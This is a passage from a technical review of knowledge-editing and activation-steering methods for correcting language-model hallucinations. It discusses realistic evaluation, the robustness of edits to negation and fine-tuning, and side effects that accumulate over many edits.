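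Yang and colleagues designed a test without this help. The model receives an instruction along with the question, generates each word of its answer from its own earlier output, and ends the answer itself. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judges the answer. Their dataset, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets. They edited one fact at a time, restoring the original model before each edit, and used only questions that the model had got wrong before editing.

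On Llama 2 7B, six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors, whereas earlier work had reported 96.8%. GRACE and WISE lowered the 38.5% average.

| Method | Errors corrected in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% |
| ROME | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% |
| MEND | 33.3% |
| WISE | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 1.2% |

FT-M's score agrees with the result of about 60% in HalluEditBench, even though the questions come from different sources.

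The low scores came mainly from the change in scoring rather than the new questions. When Yang and colleagues applied both kinds of scoring to the same edits on three models, average efficacy fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit.

They then changed the parts of the test one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the next table adds one change to those in the rows above it.

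| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scoring | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| An instruction accompanies the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

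Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe flaw because it gives the model both the words and the length of the right answer. Revealing the length inflated scores more than revealing the words for every method except GRACE. ROME's score fell 7.9 points when the model had to continue from its own words and 22.7 points when it had to end the answer itself.

Some of what the models added was false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model gave the target answer, "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another case involved repetition, which is a flaw but not a hallucination: a model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics but repeated his name several times. The low scores reflect both false statements and failures to stop, so the 38.5% figure may understate how many factual errors editing removes.

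The choice of test also changes which method looks best. GRACE scores highest on efficacy in HalluEditBench but corrects only 1–2% of errors in the test by Yang and colleagues. HalluEditBench measures efficacy with the same questions it used to find the errors, while Yang and colleagues put an instruction before each question. The added instruction probably moves the activation outside the radius where GRACE applies its correction. GRACE's low generalisation scores in HalluEditBench suggest the same weakness.

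Judging by text alone can cause errors too. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) manually checked a method that looks for a matching string in the model's output, and found that it tends to count wrong answers as correct. For example, a sentence that denies Pachocki is chief scientist still contains the right string. The language model that Yang and colleagues used as a judge can in principle catch such cases, though it can also make mistakes.

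Realistic tests still give some support for knowledge editing when only a single edit is made. ROME corrected 69.1% of Llama 3's errors on QAEdit, and Yang and colleagues report consistently strong locality. Huang and colleagues report low locality scores in HalluEditBench, but they asked about the subject of the edit, whereas Yang and colleagues asked about unrelated subjects, such as the date of a clock tower in London. ROME uses much the same key for every question about a subject, so Huang and colleagues' test is harder to pass.

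Editing was less successful when the researchers made 1,000 edits to one model, one after another, instead of a single edit. FT-M then answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly on average, and the other methods averaged 9.3%. MEMIT did better when it inserted all 1,000 facts at once, but still scored below 30%.

### Do edits teach a fact or a shortcut?

A model can produce the right name without treating the corrected fact as true. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that editing often creates a shortcut from the subject to the new answer that ignores the words between them. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input makes a neural network give a chosen output. Both procedures look for the smallest change that produces the desired output, and neither requires that change to respect meaning.

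They tested this by adding the word "not". In one example, an edit changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English. After a successful edit, the model should continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not give that answer when the prompt ends in "is not". They also tested the reverse by inserting the statement that her language is *not* English and then using the ordinary prompt.

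Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, using four datasets and two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each dataset, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the edited answer after editing with MEMIT. If the model took account of "not", the percentages in the last two columns would be low.

| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
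|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 97.8% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 95.6% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 73.7% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The design of locate-then-edit methods makes such failures likely. They write the new value at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux", before "is" or "is not" can affect the key. The edited layer therefore adds the same push towards "English" in both cases, and only later computation can counteract it. These methods also search for a value that makes the model give the new answer, but the search includes no prompts where that answer would be wrong.

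Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but the Wiki-CounterFact results do not support this. On that dataset, Llama 3 gave the edited answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts, depending on the method, so edited models can sometimes take account of negation. The main experiments also compare edited models only with one another. Language models may handle "is not" poorly even for facts they learned in ordinary training, and testing them on such facts would show how much of the failure comes from editing.

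Their other test avoids negation by asking Qwen2.5 whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" are true or false. The expected answer was always "true", since each statement expressed an edited fact. After editing with MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact, the model produced the new answer for 93.4% of prompts but judged only 37.3% of the statements true. It therefore rejected the edited facts more often than it would have by guessing, which would give about 50%.

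On ZsRE, all nine methods had between 46% and 55% accuracy on the true-or-false test. The lower scores on Multi-CounterFact may be partly because its new answers are false by design and contradict what the model learned in training. Correcting a hallucination replaces a false answer with a true one, so the conflict could be smaller if the training text also supported the true answer.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines "superficial editing", where a model gives the new answer to an ordinary question but returns to the old one after a specially chosen prompt. It traces the problem to the residual stream at the subject's last token in earlier layers and to certain attention heads in later layers. It reports that some of these heads still carry the original fact and help cause the old answer to return.

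One response to the shortcut problem is to limit overfitting, where an edit fits its training prompt so closely that it fails on others. Liu and colleagues included MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT designed to do this. On Llama 3 and Multi-CounterFact, it slightly reduced wrong use of the edited answer, from 69.4% to 66.9% for negated prompts and from 81.5% to 75.6% when the edit itself was negated. On Qwen2.5, it also cut efficacy on ordinary prompts from 93.4% to 65.0%, so the lower error rates there do not show that the model learned the fact better.

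Defenders of editing can also point out that 2,000 edits are a harder test than one. Liu and colleagues gave every method AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits, which may help explain why MEMIT's basic scores were much higher than in the long sequence tested by Yang and colleagues. But the edits could still have interfered with one another, and the experiments do not show how often a single edit creates a shortcut. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) provides some evidence that even single edits cause hidden problems. It reports that methods that change the weights consistently make models more uncertain when researchers vary the prompts, and that existing tests substantially overestimate how reliable single edits are.

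### Do edits survive fine-tuning?

A correction also needs to survive further training. Companies often fine-tune models for particular jobs, which can change the weights that hold an edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, studied this effect in 254 combinations of models, editing methods, numbers of edits and types of fine-tuning. After editing the models, they trained them on commonsense reasoning questions or on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts.

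They compared full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, with two lighter methods, LoRA and the related DoRA. The table shows efficacy on ZsRE for models with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, before and after training on the commonsense questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.3% | 82–85% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 55% | 24.7% |
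| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 50–52% | 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning did the most damage to the edits on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 but almost none on GPT-J. MEMIT's edits were often more durable than AlphaEdit's. With 100 edits to Llama 2, MEMIT's efficacy fell from 86.0% to 72–76% after the lighter fine-tuning methods and to 22.7% after full fine-tuning.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits may be fragile because of its main safeguard, which places them in little-used directions. Fine-tuning can overwrite these directions without making the model worse at its training task, so training does not penalize the overwriting. They also found that fine-tuning changed activations much more than editing did and across more layers, which fits a broader version of this explanation.

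Some of the measured loss may come from a change in answer format. The commonsense dataset consists of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so training on it may change how a model begins its answers. On ZsRE, an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's most likely output, so a model that has learned to answer in another format could fail this test without losing the fact.

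Average scores can also hide the loss of individual edits, so Cheng and colleagues counted how many successful edits failed after fine-tuning. On GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, efficacy fell by less than five points after LoRA fine-tuning, but about 22% of the successful edits had failed. Other edits that had failed at first began to work and made up for most of the loss. A developer who needs a particular correction to last would have to test it again after fine-tuning.

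When fine-tuning removes an edit, the old answer does not always come back. One edit replaced Paris with Philadelphia as the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. If this happened to a real correction, the user would get a new hallucination instead of the old one. In the examples the researchers examined, edits with common words as answers, such as "English" and "piano", tended to survive, while those with rare words, such as "Lecanorales" (an order of fungi), tended to disappear.

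Cheng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning only the edited layers, or only the others, removes more edits than fine-tuning all layers. For Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, they give efficacies of 57.8% and 60.3% after partial fine-tuning and 90.6% after fine-tuning all layers. However, their main results for the same model and number of edits put efficacy after LoRA and DoRA at only 52–57%. If those are the right figures for comparison, partial fine-tuning has no advantage in removing edits.

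The researchers propose protecting edits during fine-tuning by either penalising changes to the activations in edited layers or keeping the new training out of the directions that the edits use, but they have not tested either method. A developer who controls both fine-tuning and editing can avoid the problem by editing last, but one who publishes an edited model cannot control how others train it.

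## Does representation editing correct hallucinations when the fact is not stored?

A general truth vector, such as ITI's, carries no information about any particular fact. The model adds the same vector for every question, so the right answer has to come from the weights.

If this argument is right, steering towards truth will correct some recall failures but almost no encoding failures, since a model can still guess a missing fact correctly. A vector that makes the model decline to answer prevents a hallucination without correcting it. The argument doesn't apply to methods such as GRACE, whose vectors each hold a supplied answer.

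### Errors with and without knowledge

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted models' errors by whether the model knew the answer, then steered the models on those errors. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of short factual questions. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most likely words and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted the model as knowing the fact if all six answers matched the reference, and attributed the error to missing knowledge if none did. On TriviaQA, Gemma 2 was right all six times on 67% of the questions and wrong all six times on 29%. The researchers set aside the remaining 4%.

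Simhi and colleagues tested questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, so they had to induce errors before they could correct any. They did this by placing different texts before the question, such as a plain request for help, an instruction to be accurate, or a story about a weak student called Bob taking a hard test. Llama 3.1, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. With these texts, 4–6% of the known answers on TriviaQA and 7–14% on Natural Questions became wrong. The new prompts also contained one sample question and answer instead of three, which may account for some of the errors.

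The steering procedure closely follows ITI. For each kind of error, the researchers computed the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, then added five times that difference to the activations of 48 attention heads. The table shows how many errors this corrected when the prompts resembled ordinary requests.

| Model | Questions | Errors with knowledge corrected | Errors without knowledge corrected |
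|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 21.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 13.4% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 15.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 19.0% | 5.4% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 18.5% | 6.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 23.2% | 5.3% |

Across all the prompts, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on TriviaQA when the model had stored the fact and 5–7% when it had not. On Natural Questions, it corrected 7–23% and 2–7%, respectively. The gap was narrowest for Gemma 2 with the story about Bob, at 7.3% versus 4.9%.

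In a preliminary test with Llama 3.1, doubling the strength of the edit widened the gap. The share of errors corrected rose from 13% to 29% when the model had the relevant knowledge, but only from 2.4% to 3.6% when it did not. The test used a single split of the data and about 80 questions of each kind, so the 2.4% and 3.6% represent only two or three questions. Doubling the strength also made about 10% of the right answers wrong, compared with 2% before, and the researchers kept the lower strength.

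These results partly support ITI's approach. Steering corrected some errors outside TruthfulQA when different researchers tested it on newer models that wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. A probe trained on errors from one type of prompt also detected errors from the other types almost as well, which suggests that errors with knowledge share something that a vector can act on. However, the three models made these errors on largely different questions, so a developer would have to collect examples for each model.

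Steering failed to correct about four in five of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer. These should have been among the easiest recall failures to correct, since the model had just answered the same questions correctly six times. Returning to the original prompt would have corrected all of them.

A method that steers only when the model seems unsure, as DynaSteer does, would also miss some of these errors. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. The models were highly certain of 9–43% of the wrong answers they gave despite having the knowledge, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

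#### What six wrong answers prove

Steering can correct more errors without knowledge than errors with it, even though it corrects only 5% of the former and 21% of the latter, because errors without knowledge are much more common. At the rates above, Gemma 2 would make about 25 errors with knowledge and 291 without it in 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Steering would correct about five of the 25 and 14 of the 291. Most of the corrections would therefore be in the group where the argument implies there should be almost none.

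Some of those 14 facts were probably already in the weights. All six answers came from the same wording of the question, with little randomness, so this test is less thorough than those of Kim and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may store a fact and still consistently fail to produce it.

Scoring may explain other corrections. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, and when the researchers checked 40 supposed hallucinations by hand, one was essentially correct. If steering reworded such an answer to match the reference, the change would count as a correction. Some corrections may also be lucky guesses.

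Steering may also make right answers wrong. The vector fitted to errors Gemma made despite having the knowledge spoiled 1.1% of its right answers. In the same 1,000 questions, that would be about seven answers spoiled, compared with the five errors the vector would correct. This estimate is rough because it depends on one or two answers in each test run.

#### A circular test

Simhi and colleagues assumed, rather than tested, that steering can succeed only where the model has the knowledge. They took the difference in success rates as evidence that they had sorted the errors properly. The same difference can't also prove the assumption, because if steering had worked equally well on both groups, they could have blamed the sorting.

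The sorting did not depend on steering, though, so the difference still needs an explanation. The obvious one is that the fact is missing. Another is that errors with knowledge are easily reversed. Adding a sentence to the prompt was enough to replace the right answer, which may have remained a close second, so almost any disturbance might bring it back. Adding a random vector of the same length, as Li and colleagues did for ITI, would test this second explanation. Simhi and colleagues compare different sites and strengths but do not report such a control.

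They also computed a separate vector for each kind of error. This tested steering fairly on errors where the model lacks the knowledge, because it did not rely on a vector made for the other kind. But a developer does not know in advance which kind of error a question will produce, and would have to use one vector for both or predict the kind first.

### Seven models and no corrections

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found no benefit from steering. They asked seven models, ranging from a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 7B, 500 questions from TriviaQA. For each model, they trained a probe to predict from the residual stream whether the answer would be wrong. They then computed the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the residual stream while the model answered.

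The researchers tried six edit strengths, from three standard deviations in one direction to three in the other. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any errors. They repeated the test at the last layer and with some randomness in word choice, again without success.

Roy and colleagues' intervention was much narrower than ITI. It changed one layer along one direction, only at the position just before the answer begins, whereas ITI changes many attention heads at every token of the answer. Roy and colleagues see two possible explanations for their result. The direction may correlate with hallucination without helping to cause it, or it may help cause it but need to be changed at more positions or layers, or by a different amount. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

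Neither explanation easily accounts for a correction rate of exactly zero. Steering corrected a few per cent of errors even in the group that Simhi and colleagues classed as lacking knowledge. A model that chooses its words with some randomness should also occasionally answer a question correctly after getting it wrong, with or without steering. Roy and colleagues do not report how many answers the vector changed or how many right answers it made wrong, so a fault in the procedure or the scoring remains possible.

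In a preliminary test by Simhi and colleagues, adding the vector to the residual stream at five layers also corrected no errors, and it made every right answer wrong. The steering was evidently far too strong, so we can't infer much from this test about weaker steering.

Roy and colleagues did not separate errors by whether the model had stored the fact, so their result cannot show that steering fails because facts are missing. If the result holds up, it points to a broader weakness in steering, because the model had presumably stored some of the facts it got wrong but failed to recall them. Roy and colleagues suggest using the probe to warn of errors instead of steering. In some of the larger models, the probe detected signs of an error before the first word of the answer, early enough for software to block the answer or search for the fact.

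### Storing a fact in a vector

A developer who knows the missing fact could try to put it into a steering vector. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested this with 12 facts about an invented user, such as a dog's name, which the models could not have learned in training.

To store "My dog's name is Pepper", Jumle ran a model twice on the same ordinary follow-up messages, once after that sentence and once without it. Subtracting one set of activations from the other and averaging over the tokens of each message gave the change that the sentence had caused. In a later conversation that did not mention the name, the model continued from

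*h* + α*g*Δ

at three of its last layers. Here Δ is the stored change, α is the strength, and *g* is 1 if the conversation resembles the one in which the fact was stored and 0 otherwise. Nobody trained or adjusted Δ.

Jumle then gave the models tasks that required the facts, such as writing a birthday message to the user's sister. The table shows how often the models used the right fact in a coherent reply and how often they mentioned it in some other way.

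| | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use with the fact in the prompt | 96% | 98% |
| Correct use with the vector, at the best strength (α = 1) | 15% | 12% |
| Mention without correct use, at double strength (α = 2) | 89% | 86% |

At low strength, the models usually replied with some form of "I don't know." At double strength, most replies were loops. When a user asked for the dog's name, a typical reply was "I" followed by "Pepper" over and over. The models also couldn't use the fact to answer "Is my dog called Pepper?" Without the vector, they answered "No" to all such questions and were right half the time. Adding the vector never improved their accuracy, but with the fact in the prompt, they were right 94% of the time. About 98% of replies to unrelated prompts were identical with and without the vector, so the gate did not cause these failures.

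#### Why the fact does not survive

Jumle's explanation is that when the sentence about Pepper is in the prompt, attention heads can retrieve the information relevant to each new question from it. A stored vector is a single average, fixed before the question is asked. Averaging removes whatever varies between questions and leaves mainly a push towards the word "Pepper", which the model receives at every position whether or not the word belongs there.

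Jumle checked what the vectors held by passing them through the model's output layer, which converts a vector into a score for every token. Halfway through the network, the fact's word typically ranked around 70,000th in a vocabulary of about 248,000. It reached the top ten only in roughly the last sixth of the layers, where the model is already forming its next-word prediction. This method is only approximate in earlier layers.

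In a follow-up experiment on two small models, Jumle tested where the name is represented when the prompt contains the fact. Jumle ran the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and a version with "Rocky" in place of "Pepper", then copied activations from the first run into the second. Copying them at the word "dog" in the question had no effect, but copying them at the position of the name, in all but the later layers, fully reversed the models' preference from Rocky to Pepper. The models were using the name at the position where the user had stated it, and adding a vector at other positions does not recreate it there.

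Vectors conveyed general preferences slightly better than facts. Jumle scored recommendations from −1, against the user's preference, to +1, in line with it. Vectors for traits such as being vegetarian raised the score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the prompt stated the trait. Doubling the vectors' strength made 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger one's incoherent. A truth direction resembles a preference more than a fact because it should push many different answers the same way, which may be why steering can raise truthfulness at all.

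#### What the experiment does not rule out

The study covers only 12 facts and two models from one family, and language models judged the replies without a human check. The result for facts held up across several judges, though Jumle excluded one judge that often marked replies as using a name they did not contain.

Zhao and Wu (2026) similarly report in *TASK Memory* that a model given their steering vectors without the accompanying text answered 1.7% of CounterFact questions, no more than the unmodified model. However, they had designed those vectors to hold no facts.

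An activation vector can carry a fact if it is fitted to the right answer and inserted in the right place. ROME does this by searching for a value, and GRACE does it with a codebook. Jumle's vectors are instead computed as averages, and the model adds them throughout the conversation. Jumle also cites a memory that was trained together with its model and does carry facts. The evidence counts against using general truth vectors or untrained averages to supply missing facts, but it doesn't rule out fitted vectors.

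### What a better TruthfulQA score means

Most of the evidence for steering towards truth comes from TruthfulQA, which is a poor test of missing facts. Its questions invite common misconceptions that many web pages correct. A model has probably seen both the misconception and the correction, so its errors are likely to be recall failures. A method could therefore greatly improve a model's score without supplying any facts that the weights lack.

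A higher score may not mean more right answers, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The combined score for truthful and informative answers accounts for this but can obscure other changes. Huang shows this with DoLa, which chooses the next word by comparing a model's predictions at early and late layers. DoLa isn't representation editing, but researchers test it on the same benchmark. The table divides LLaMA 33B's answers into three groups, calculated from the scores Huang quotes.

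| Answers on TruthfulQA | Before | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
| True but uninformative | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| False | 37.5% | 43.6% |

The combined score rose by 17 points, but the model also made more false statements because it was much more willing to answer and some of the new answers were wrong. Steering can have the opposite effect, as ITI did with Vicuna. Developers might therefore choose different methods from the same results, depending on whether they want fewer false statements or more correct answers.

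Huang recommends reporting how many questions a model answers alongside how often it is wrong. If *C* is the share of questions that it answers and *R* is its error rate on those, then the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer is

*C* × *R*

Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After steering, it answers only 70 and gets 21 (30%) wrong. Hallucinations have fallen by almost half, but correct answers have also fallen, from 60 to 49. Steering could produce these totals without correcting any answers if the model declined 19 questions that it used to get wrong and 11 that it used to get right.

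The same problem arises within longer answers, where a model can raise the share of its claims that are supported by leaving out the difficult ones. Huang therefore advises counting the supported claims as well. If a document gives the place of an event but not the date, a model that gives only the place provides more information than one that declines the whole question, but a simple count of refusals does not capture this difference.

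Researchers could test missing facts more directly by asking about events that happened after a model's training data ends. For example, they could ask a model trained before May 2024 to name OpenAI's chief scientist, count only "Jakub Pachocki" as a correction, and count refusals separately. A general truth vector should do no better than guessing on such questions.

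## What else changes when weights or representations are edited?

An edit that corrects one answer can also affect answers to other questions, weaken the model's reasoning or change how it responds to requests. Some of these side effects appear after a single edit, and others only after hundreds.

### Facts about the same subject

Weight edits disturb other facts about the edited subject markedly more than unrelated facts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, using 1,000 sample edits on Llama 3 8B and four methods (FT-L, MEND, ROME and AlphaEdit). For each edit, they tested one other fact about the same subject and one unrelated fact. If the edit changed the president of the United States, these could be the country's capital and the founder of Microsoft. The result is consistent with HalluEditBench's low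 locality scores, which also come from questions about the edited subject.

The model's vector for "United States" carries information about the president, the capital and much else. ROME and AlphaEdit protect facts stored under other keys, but questions about the same subject have very similar keys, so this safeguard cannot keep an edit to the president from also changing the capital.

The method that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose, DiKE, protects part of the output instead. They train a network to split the subject's vector into a part related to the edited fact and a part that holds the subject's other facts. DiKE then looks for an edit that changes the first part and leaves the second alone. The solution takes MEMIT's change to the matrix and multiplies it by a correction:

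Δ = (*W*₃ᵀ*W*₃ + *I*)⁻¹ Δ_MEMIT

Here *W*₃ is the matrix that picks out the subject's other facts, and *I* is the identity matrix. If *W*₃ maps a direction to zero, the change along that direction stays the same. If *W*₃ stretches a direction by a factor of 3, the change along it shrinks to 1/(3² + 1), or a tenth, of its original size.

Zhang and colleagues report that DiKE preserves substantially more facts about the edited subject, with efficacy close to that of other leading methods. Its network learns to separate the edited fact from the subject's other facts by training on examples of those other facts, so how well it preserves them probably depends on how well the examples cover what the model has stored.

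A general truth vector applies regardless of subject, so its side effects can appear in any answer. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, steering turned up to 7% of correct answers into wrong ones.

### Many edits to one model

Ren and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of side effects from weight editing. They edited models one fact at a time, without restoring the original weights between edits, and tested them after the last edit. The models wrote their own answers, and Qwen2.5 72B judged whether these matched the expected ones. It agreed with human judgements in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

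For comparison, they included a retrieval method called selective contextual reasoning (SCR). SCR stores the new facts as text, finds those that are relevant to a question, filters them and adds the remaining ones to the prompt. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after edits for the whole ZsRE dataset.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
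| No edits | 2.70% | 2.40% | 14.26% | 3.68% |
| ROME, MEMIT, MEND | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| WISE | 2.84% | 2.46% | 10.30% | 2.35% |
| GRACE | 60.34% | 2.69% | 10.91% | 3.33% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49% | 55.50% | 8.38% | 8.56% |
| SCR | 84.40% | 75.56% | 16.03% | 46.41% |

Models edited with ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost their edits and stopped giving acceptable answers to any of the questions, including the unrelated ones. The model edited with AlphaEdit kept most of its corrections but could rarely draw further conclusions from them.

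The locality scores evidently measure agreement with a reference answer rather than the share of answers that stay the same, since the unedited model scores only 14.26% instead of 100%. AlphaEdit's 8.38% is therefore a loss of about two fifths from a low starting point. In a second check, AlphaEdit left 20.68% of answers unchanged word for word after a single edit and 1.31% after the full sequence. This test is strict, because a harmless rewording counts as a change.

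On the second check, SCR kept 45.96% of answers after the full sequence, WISE kept 67.18% and GRACE kept all of them. However, a method can preserve answers simply because it rarely changes the model's output. In the table, the model answered hardly any more questions correctly with WISE than it did unedited, and GRACE's corrections almost never carried over to a rephrased question.

#### When the damage appears

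Ren and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 at several points along the sequence. The next table shows efficacy on ZsRE.

| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 200 | 0% | 73% | 84% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Whole dataset | 0% | 0% | 69% |

MEND started at 18% and reached zero by the tenth edit. MEMIT failed much later and with little warning. The model was nearly as good after 500 edits as after 20, but it no longer worked by 1,000 edits.

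How well AlphaEdit works over many edits depends on how strongly it penalizes large changes. Ren and colleagues tested two penalty strengths on Llama 3. With the weaker penalty, efficacy was 86.55% for single edits and 37.20% after the full sequence. With a penalty ten times as strong, it was 64.95% and 66.72%. A developer who plans many edits may therefore have to accept more failures at the start.

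On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, neither setting prevented a collapse to almost zero after the full sequence. This is hard to reconcile with the 93.2% efficacy that Cheng and colleagues measured on Llama 2 7B after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. Ren and colleagues used the chat version of the model and judged whole answers, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap.

Methods that keep corrections outside the original weights do not have to accumulate damage in this way. GRACE stores each correction as a separate entry in a codebook, so its efficacy on Llama 2 13B barely changed, from 47.81% for single edits to 47.35% after the full sequence. The number of edits hardly applies to a general truth vector, since the model adds the same vector however many questions it answers.

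#### The comparison with retrieval

SCR had a higher average score than every weight-editing method in these tests, but it did not score highest on every measure. For single edits to Qwen3 14B, ROME corrected 68.49% of the questions and SCR only 49.27%. SCR's advantage was largest on portability, where the model has to use the new fact. The tests also favoured SCR, because its store contained a matching entry for every edited question and little else.

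The gap was also wide for events. *ELKEN* is a dataset of invented events, each containing linked facts. For example, Paul Wight founds NexGen Technologies in Bergen and appoints Martin Allen as its CEO. After a sequence of edits, Llama 3.1 answered 14.22% of questions about the events correctly with AlphaEdit and 53.04% with SCR, up from 7.08% before editing. Locality fell from 56.73% to 19.96% with AlphaEdit and to 50.90% with SCR. Part of the difference may come from how the events were prepared. Weight-editing methods need triplets, so GPT-4o first split each event into separate facts, while SCR received the original text.

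Weight editing is faster once the edits are in place. According to Ren and colleagues, AlphaEdit took 14.07 per edit and 0.83 per answer, while SCR needed no editing time but took 1.67 per answer with 100 stored facts and 1.75 with 1,000. Their table gives no units. If the times are in seconds, 1,000 edits take about 14,070 seconds in advance and then save 0.92 seconds per question, so AlphaEdit takes less total time after roughly 15,300 questions. A popular service would pass that number quickly, but its answers would come from a model damaged by the edits.

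### Why a small change can spread

Ren and colleagues explain the damage by comparing the size of an edit with the normal size of a layer's output. They run a model on *n* texts, record the output vectors of one layer and subtract the average. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds perpendicular directions in which these vectors vary and gives each direction a singular value, σ. Along that direction, the output typically has a size of σ/√*n*. If an edit shifts the output by *c* along the same direction, the relative change is

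*R* = √*n* · |*c*| / σ

Suppose *n* is 10,000 and the edit shifts the output by 0.01. In a direction where σ is 500, the typical size is 5, so *R* is 0.002 and the shift is negligible. In a direction where σ is 0.1, the typical size is 0.001, so *R* is 10 and the shift is ten times the typical size.

Real layers have directions with far smaller singular values. At layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is 537.5 and the smallest is about 0.000007. Ren and colleagues call this unevenness dimensional collapse and argue that it leaves the model fragile. In the worst case, every edit would push the output the same way along a weak direction, and *R* would grow in proportion to the number of edits, so 1,000 edits would multiply it by 1,000. If each edit pushed randomly one way or the other, the pushes would partly cancel, and 1,000 edits would multiply *R* by about 32.

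#### Does a large relative change matter?

The formula for *R* is correct by construction, but a large value does not show that the model will behave differently. Later layers may not use a direction in which the output hardly varies. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that these weak directions may not carry meaning, and they present the theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

Their own measurements count against the simplest version of it. After a single AlphaEdit edit to Llama 3.1, *R* exceeded 1 in more than 99% of directions at every layer they list, yet AlphaEdit held up best over long sequences of edits. After a single MEND edit, it did so in fewer than 1% of directions, yet MEND destroyed the model within ten edits.

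The averages are also misleading. At layer 5, the mean *R* for AlphaEdit was 339, but nearly all of that came from one direction out of 4,096, which had an *R* of 1.38 million. The other directions averaged in the low single digits.

Some of the change measured after an edit may come from the way the researchers compared the edited and original models. At layer 20, single edits with AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME all changed the output by an average of 2.71, although the three methods compute different edits. That is more than the typical size of the output along its strongest direction, which is 537.5/√100,000, or 1.70. An edit that shifted the output on ordinary text that much should do obvious harm, but a single edit with these methods usually leaves the model working.

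Ren and colleagues then used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, to test whether *R* and performance change together as edits accumulate. For ROME, a larger *R* was associated with lower scores on all four measures, with correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. For MEMIT, the correlation with efficacy was −0.96, but the correlation with generalisation was not statistically significant. For AlphaEdit, none of the correlations was significant, and three of the four were positive. They excluded MEND because it collapsed too quickly.

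Even the strong correlations are weak evidence that *R* causes the damage, because each extra edit both raises *R* and does damage. The two would be correlated even if *R* had nothing to do with the damage. Comparing models with the same number of edits but different values of *R* would be a better test.

#### Representation shattering

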